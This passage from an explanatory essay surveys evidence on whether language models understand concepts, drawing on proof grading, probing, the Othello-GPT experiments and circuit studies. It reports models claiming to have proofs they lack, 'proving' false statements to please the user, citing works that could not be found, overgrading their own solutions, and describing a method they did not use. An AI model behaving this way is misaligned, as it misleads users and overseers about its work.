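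The questions differ too. In the medical cases, the two patients were alike in nearly everything, so it helped to know which details the model had used. The questions written by language models often depend on facts that the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues give an example from the earlier work, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. If the related question is nearly a paraphrase, the reader can repeat the first answer and ignore the explanation. Giving people the medical cases would show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions and how much from the readers.

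The best related question for testing a concept is a variant of the problem that has a different answer. For example, if a model answers "swap" to the Monty Hall problem and its explanation relies on the host knowing where the car is, the tester should ask about a host who slips and reveals a goat by accident, since swapping then doesn't improve the odds.

There is also no settled measure of faithfulness. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) ranked models' explanations by two recent measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially.

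### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A good explanation should lead other readers to the same conclusion. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested this on five openly available reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 problems that require working out a clinical value, such as a risk score, from a patient's notes. One model wrote out its reasoning, and a separate model deleted any explicit statement of the answer. The researchers then put the remaining reasoning where a second model would normally write its own, and had that model answer.

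Shared reasoning raised the rate at which pairs of models agreed from 25% to as much as 66%. Average accuracy rose much less, from 29% with no written reasoning to at most 40% with any kind of shared reasoning. So when agreement reached 66%, at least a quarter of all pairs must have agreed on a wrong answer.

Poor reasoning could also make a better model less accurate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b got 45% of the problems right with no written reasoning, but only 24% when given the smallest model's reasoning. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further on the medical problems. When the other models were given its reasoning, agreement among them rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

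This agreement measures how strongly a text influences its readers' answers. It doesn't show that the reasoning is right, or that it produced the first model's answer. It may also overstate the influence of the reasoning, because deleting the final answer to a calculation can leave the last sum for readers to add up. On a second set of problems, where models had to state the rule behind some examples, agreement rose only from 54% to 62%.

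### Right answers without proofs

A mathematical proof is an explanation that experts can check line by line, whatever produced it. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which a solver can sometimes find without knowing why it is right.

One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for the country's best school pupils, asks for every positive whole number k that makes

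(C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ) ÷ (n + 1)

a whole number for every positive whole number n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. With n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) ÷ 3, which is whole only when k is even. A few more trials suggest that every even k works, and this is the right answer. But nobody can try every n, so a proof needs a general argument.

In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models that year's six problems, four times each. Two experts marked every solution out of 7, for a maximum total of 42. On the problem about k, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. The best total was 12.6, from a version of DeepSeek-R1 released after the contest, and seven models scored 2 or less. Such models were already matching top human competitors in contests that mark only the final answer.

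The graders found faulty logic most often. Models also tested a pattern on small cases and stated that it held in general, or called a crucial step trivial. On the sixth problem, all four of Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts cited works that the graders could not find. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, although in two attempts o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues write that human contestants, by contrast, typically know whether they have succeeded, but the study didn't measure this.

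Unsound proofs can look convincing, at least to a model. When o3-mini graded its own solutions using the experts' marking scheme, it gave them 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9.

By the following year, the best models had closed this gap. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the same research groups, reports these scores.

| Model | Contests marked on the final answer | Proofs, USAMO 2026 | False statements it did not claim to prove |
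|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The scores in the first two columns come from different problems, and the olympiad has only six, so small differences mean little. Even so, Claude's results show that a high score for final answers doesn't guarantee a high score for proofs. A sceptic who relied on the 2025 results would be badly wrong about GPT-5.5. OpenAI's later models have gone beyond contest problems and produced new proofs, such as one of the cycle double cover conjecture.

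The last column shows that models still claim to prove false statements. The researchers took 87 statements from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered each to make it false, and asked the models to prove it. A model passed if it pointed out that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.5, which wrote almost perfect olympiad proofs, claimed to prove 28% of the false statements, and the other models in the table claimed to prove most of them.

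Asking for a proof may itself cause some of these failures, because it implies that the statement is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the behaviour as sycophantic, meaning that the models go along with the user. Testers could ask the same models whether each statement is true or false before asking for a proof. If a model says a statement is false and then "proves" it on request, it can recognise the falsehood but doesn't use that ability when a user expects a proof.

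A model's claim to have a proof is weak evidence, while a proof that survives checking is strong evidence. Checking also takes judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes paid experts who spent two days at Harvard grading AI solutions. They accepted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, and some solutions were borderline.

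### Consistency between related judgements

A tester can also look for contradictions without asking for an explanation. Once the Monty Hall host has opened a door, the chances of winning by staying and by swapping must add up to 1. If a model gives 2/3 for swapping in one conversation and 1/2 for staying in another, at least one answer is wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) applied this idea to judgements about which events are plausible. Such judgements help with coreference, the task of identifying which expressions refer to the same thing. If a kid can like marmalade, so can a person, because every kid is a person. The reverse doesn't follow, since a person can knit a sweater but a baby can't. Porada found that systems based on language models gave inconsistent judgements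 as the words became more specific or more general.

That experiment first appeared in 2021 and used RoBERTa, a model from the same generation as BERT, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Porada reports that more recent language models score high on standard coreference tests but can fail after small changes that probably wouldn't trouble a person.

Contradictions show that something is wrong, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a model is right. If a model applies the three-doors shortcut even when the host opens a door by accident, it would give a 2/3 chance of winning by swapping and 1/3 by staying, which are both wrong even though they add up to 1.

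### Recalled reasons and unstated methods

A model can recall a good explanation just as it can recall a definition it fails to use. An explanation is better evidence when the problem is new and we can check each step, because a model without the concept would have little to copy.

A poor explanation doesn't show that the method behind the answer was poor. English speakers say "a big red car" and would find "a red big car" odd, but few can state the rule they are following. People also give confident reasons for mistakes, as some did in the experiment with the stew. Models' explanations can also be wrong, as when Claude adds two numbers by one method and describes another.

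A model that answers correctly but explains its answers badly can therefore still meet the working standard adopted earlier. It would fail if the stated range included explaining, and the range for a model that tutors students should include it.

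## Evidence from inside the model

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may be wrong, but researchers can also examine its computation. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word. Anyone with a copy of an open model can record this internal activity, or change it partway through and run the remaining layers on the result.

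Such work can support three claims about a concept, each stronger than the one before.

| Claim | Method | What it would mean for the Monty Hall problem |
|---|---|---|
| The activity encodes information about the concept | Train a probe, a simple classifier, to read that information from the activity | A probe can tell whether the host knew where the car was |
| The model uses this information to answer | Intervene: change that part of the activity and see whether the answer changes | Changing "knew" to "didn't know" turns 2/3 into 1/2 |
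| The same mechanism serves all instances | Find the circuit, the parts of the network that carry out the task, on one version and test it on others | The same parts handle a company that publishes only its successful drug trials |

A probe can appear to support the first claim by accident. The model's activity contains traces of the words in the prompt, so a probe that seems to detect the host's ignorance may only be detecting the word "slipped". A tester would have to check the probe on stories that convey the same fact in other words. Even if the probe passed, the model might carry the information without using it.

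### Reading a board that the network never saw

The best evidence for the first two claims together comes from Othello-GPT. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the position, and a disc may change colour several times during a game.

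Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They didn't give it the board or the rules. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network, the rate was 0.02%, so it can't have been reproducing whole games from its training data.

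Legal moves alone don't show that a model tracks the Othello board, since the taxi models also made almost entirely legal turns and their maps were still incoherent. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's internal activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of the squares. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was wrong about only 1.7%.

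A flexible probe might compute the position from traces of the moves, even if the network had not computed it. To check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network with random settings. That probe's error rate never fell below 25%, so the trained network does most of the computing of the position.

A probe may fail because the tester trained it to detect the wrong distinction. The earlier linear probe, which was trained to tell black discs from white, classified only about 75% of squares correctly. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so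 knowing which discs belong to the player about to move is more useful to it than knowing their colour.

### Moving the discs

To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues altered the network's activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's top choices with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The choices contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones.

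The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edits. This is the experiment's most persuasive result because nothing in the training data resembled those positions. Li and colleagues had to repeat each edit at several layers because later layers otherwise used the original information and partly undid the edit.

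Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activity at each layer:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

Here α sets the strength of the push. Pushing a disc towards "mine" or "yours" left 0.10 errors, and pushing a square towards "empty" left 0.02. The result doesn't seem limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Mistral and Qwen, and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned similar features of the board.

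Even here, the third claim is doubtful. From about the middle of the game, the network often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete board. When few empty squares are left, a simpler rule might be enough, such as checking what surrounds each one. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, leaving 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding legal moves.

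### Improbable and impossible events

Whether an event could happen in the real world is much less clear-cut than whether a move is legal in Othello. One way to test whether a language model can tell possible events from impossible ones is to compare the probabilities it gives to sentences describing them. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found that under some conditions, every model they tested did worse than chance, giving impossible sentences higher probabilities than merely unlikely ones. In one of the impossible sentences, a brake gives a car a parking ticket. But a sentence's probability also depends on which words tend to occur together, as "brake" and "car" do.

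Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the distinction inside the models. They used four categories: probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). For each pair of categories, they built a direction from sentences that differed in little besides category.

1. Record the activity at the full stop that ends each sentence.
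2. Subtract the activity for the impossible sentence from the activity for the improbable one.
3. Average these differences over many pairs. The result is the direction.
4. For a new pair, multiply each sentence's activity by the direction, number by number, and add up the products. The sentence with the higher total counts as the improbable one.

Suppose the activity had only two numbers and the direction was (2, −1). A sentence with activity (5, 1) would score 2 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 9, and one with activity (2, 3) would score 2 × 2 − 1 × 3 = 1. The first would count as improbable and the second as impossible.

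Brown University's announcement of the work, *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for categories as close as these two, compared with 50% for guessing between two sentences. The directions also worked on other researchers' sentences, including pairs that differ only in word order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Results were mixed in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

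Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions to predict how people would classify each sentence. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the table shows some of the examples they chose as illustrations, with the share of people who called each event possible and two predictions of that share.

| Event | People | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
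| Clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| Stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The press release says that where people split evenly, the models also assigned about 50%. This gives the models slightly too much credit, because the predictions came from a separate statistical model that Lepori and colleagues fitted to people's answers about the other sentences. They found that the language model's activity contains the information needed to predict human disagreement, which is a version of the first claim.

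It is also unclear exactly what the direction between improbable and impossible measures. It correlated with how likely people found the events, but also with how grammatical the sentences seemed, whether they made sense and how easy they were to imagine. A direction could separate the categories well by combining several such features, even if none of them is possibility.

The evidence for the second claim is thinner. Lepori and colleagues pushed two small models along the directions while the models completed 30 sentence openings. For "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 2B normally produced a tape measure or a ruler. When pushed towards "impossible", it produced a telescope and a microscope. Other pushes failed. For example, when Llama 3.2 3B was completing a sentence about what someone hit a ball with, it still produced a bat and a club when pushed towards "inconceivable".

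Overall, the unaltered model assigned lower probabilities to the completions as the push moved from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But any disturbance might make a model write stranger text, and the experiment compared the pushes with no push rather than with a push in a random direction. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A closer match to the Othello experiment would be to ask a model whether someone could clean a cloud, push its activity towards "probable", and see whether it answers yes.

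### Adding on a clock face

Arithmetic is a good place to examine the third claim because one procedure can cover every sum. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), another study led by Neel Nanda, found that the small network mentioned earlier adds on a circular scale by turning numbers into angles. Adding 9 and 5 this way on a clock face works as follows.

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** An hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (0, −1) for 270° and (−0.87, 0.5) for 150°.
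2. **Combine the angles.** The rules of trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total without first adding the angles. The cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These belong to 60°, which is 2 o'clock.
3. **Score every possible answer.** An answer's score is the cosine of the gap between its own angle and the total. The score is 1 if the gap is zero and lower otherwise.

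The right answer scores only slightly higher than 1 and 3 o'clock, which score 0.87 because they are just 30° away. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds the scores. Here is the effect of adding a second circle, on which each hour is a turn of 150°.

| Possible answer | Score, 30° per hour | Score, 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
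| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The network uses the same few steps to solve every addition problem in clock arithmetic. This is among the clearest examples found so far of a network using one mechanism for every instance of a problem, though the task is very small.

### Adding 36 and 59

Large language models seem to add less tidily. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that describe different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models add using trigonometry, somewhat like the small network. Nikankin and colleagues found what they call a bag of heuristics, in which many parts of the network each supply a partial clue. For example, one part might favour answers within a certain range, and another answers with a certain last digit.

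These findings are compatible. A circle with ten positions represents only a number's last digit, so a calculation with angles could supply one of the clues.

The earlier example of adding 36 and 59, which Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, shows this kind of division of labour. The model estimated the sum as 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

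The model's explanation of how it added the numbers describes a correct and plausible method, but not the one the model used. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and separately learned to add by predicting the answers to sums.

The model's method is still sound within limits. The last digits of two numbers determine the last digit of their sum, so the answer is right whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. With longer numbers, the estimate may be too rough. For 3,636 + 5,959, the last digit is again 5, but if the estimate only places the sum between 9,300 and 9,900, the model would need another mechanism to pick out 9,595 from the 60 numbers in that range that end in 5.

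### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

Multiplying long numbers shows what happens when a network fails to find such a mechanism. Each digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits. To multiply 27 by 35, we can work from the right:

- **Ones:** 7 × 5 = 35, so write 5 and carry 3.
- **Tens:** 2 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 31, plus the carried 3 makes 34, so write 4 and carry 3.
- **Hundreds:** 2 × 3 = 6, plus the carried 3 makes 9.

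The answer is 945. The running sums 35, 34 and 9 are important because each gives both the digit to write and the amount to carry.

Bai and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer without intermediate steps. Under standard training, a network got fewer than 1% of the products right, and a larger one did no better. The network learned the two rightmost digits of the answer, the leftmost digit, and eventually the third from the right. It never learned the other four, most of which depend on more pairs of input digits.

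A network of the same size got 100% of the answers right when its training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the researchers then gradually removed. Probes could read the running sums much more accurately from this network than from the one that failed. The successful network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results, and its second layer retrieved the results needed for each digit of the answer.

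Bai and colleagues then trained a network to report the running sums as well as the answer, with no written working, and it reached 99% accuracy. This confirms that the failed network lacked the running sums. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the last digit of each running sum is the corresponding digit of the answer, so the extra training supplies most of the solution. But it shows that a network of that size can solve the problem, even though standard training doesn't find the solution.

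The successful network also represented digits with waves, much like the angles of the clock. Six wave patterns, one of them constant, accounted for 84% to 99% of the variation in the numbers it used for the ten digits, depending on the part of the network. Some of that fit is automatic, because six patterns fitted to ten random numbers would account for 5/9 of the variation on average, or about 56%.

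University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication, but the experiments don't show that, because they exclude the written steps that reasoning models rely on. Bai and colleagues note that recent commercial models can do this multiplication, perhaps with tools, and cite a 2-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after further training.

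Some researchers blame networks' failure to learn multiplication on long-range dependencies, meaning that the network must combine information from distant places in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues in reply that the distance comes from writing the problem in a single line. If the products of the digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only its neighbours, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. On this view, the single line is a task demand, and failure because of it may be weak evidence about whether networks can learn to multiply.

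### Testing a circuit on other variants

A circuit found on one version of a task may or may not be the one the model uses on the next. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this directly. They estimated how much each connection in a network contributed to its answers, kept the top 5% and disabled the rest. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived:

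circuit faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with everything disabled) ÷ (preference of the full model − preference with everything disabled)

The "faithfulness" score, which here applies to circuits rather than explanations, is 1 if the circuit alone does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the disabled network. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3 and the disabled network's is −1, the score is (3 − (−1)) ÷ (4 − (−1)) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

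Rai and colleagues studied GPT-2 and two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tasks were finding who receives something ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"), recalling which object is in which box, adding, and continuing a repeated sequence. For each task, they wrote variants that kept the rule but changed the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than chance would explain.

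| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits failed to transfer in at least one direction in 93 of the 136 pairs. But three quarters of the pairs come from the boxes task, so the total reflects that task more than models in general. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 on its own variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

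If only one circuit in a pair transfers to the other variant, the two variants may still share a mechanism, because the circuit for the harder variant may contain everything the easier variant needs. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of separate mechanisms, and none of them involved addition.

Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit that scores well on a set of problems can be a mixture of separate circuits. They searched for a single circuit on a set that was half addition problems and half boxes problems. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate ones. Finding one circuit that explains a whole set of problems therefore doesn't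 show that the model solves them all in the same way.

### What a patchwork implies

One response to these findings is that the model has a patchwork of mechanisms instead of a concept. To someone who understands addition, 36 + 59 and 3,636 + 5,959 are the same kind of problem. If a model handles them with separate mechanisms, its success on one kind of sum gives less reason to expect success on another, and it may fail on a new kind without warning.

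The opposing view is that a system may have a concept by having a patchwork of methods. People also add in several ways. Someone might work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, use carrying on paper for longer numbers, and know 6 + 9 by heart, and nobody would say they lack the concept of addition. Beckmann and Queloz count reliance on many parallel mechanisms as a difference between models and people, but the difference may be one of degree.

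The circuit results favour the first view less than they might seem to. Rai and colleagues studied only tasks that a model could already do reasonably well, so a failed transfer means that the model solved two variants in partly different ways, not that it failed on either.

A single mechanism is also not enough for a broad concept. The clock network has one method, but it can't count objects or check a bill. The working standard adopted earlier doesn't limit the number of mechanisms, and a model that uses several can meet it or fail it. Claude's two paths respond to the size and last digits of the numbers, which determine the sum. A path that responded to the word "altogether" in a story problem would be a shortcut, because that word doesn't determine the sum.

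Looking inside a model is most useful when it suggests what to test next. If a model adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit, testers should try sums whose middle digits neither one determines. If it uses different circuits for the first and eighth objects in a list, they should try longer lists.

None of these experiments concerned a concept like the selection of evidence, and most used small open models because outsiders can't inspect the strongest commercial ones. In principle, a developer could find the activity inside a model that distinguishes a Monty Hall host who knows where the prize is from one who opens a door by accident, change it, and confirm that the model's answer moves from 2/3 to 1/2. A harder test would be to make the same change while the model reads about a company's published drug trials, and see whether it becomes more willing to accept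 them without asking how they were selected.
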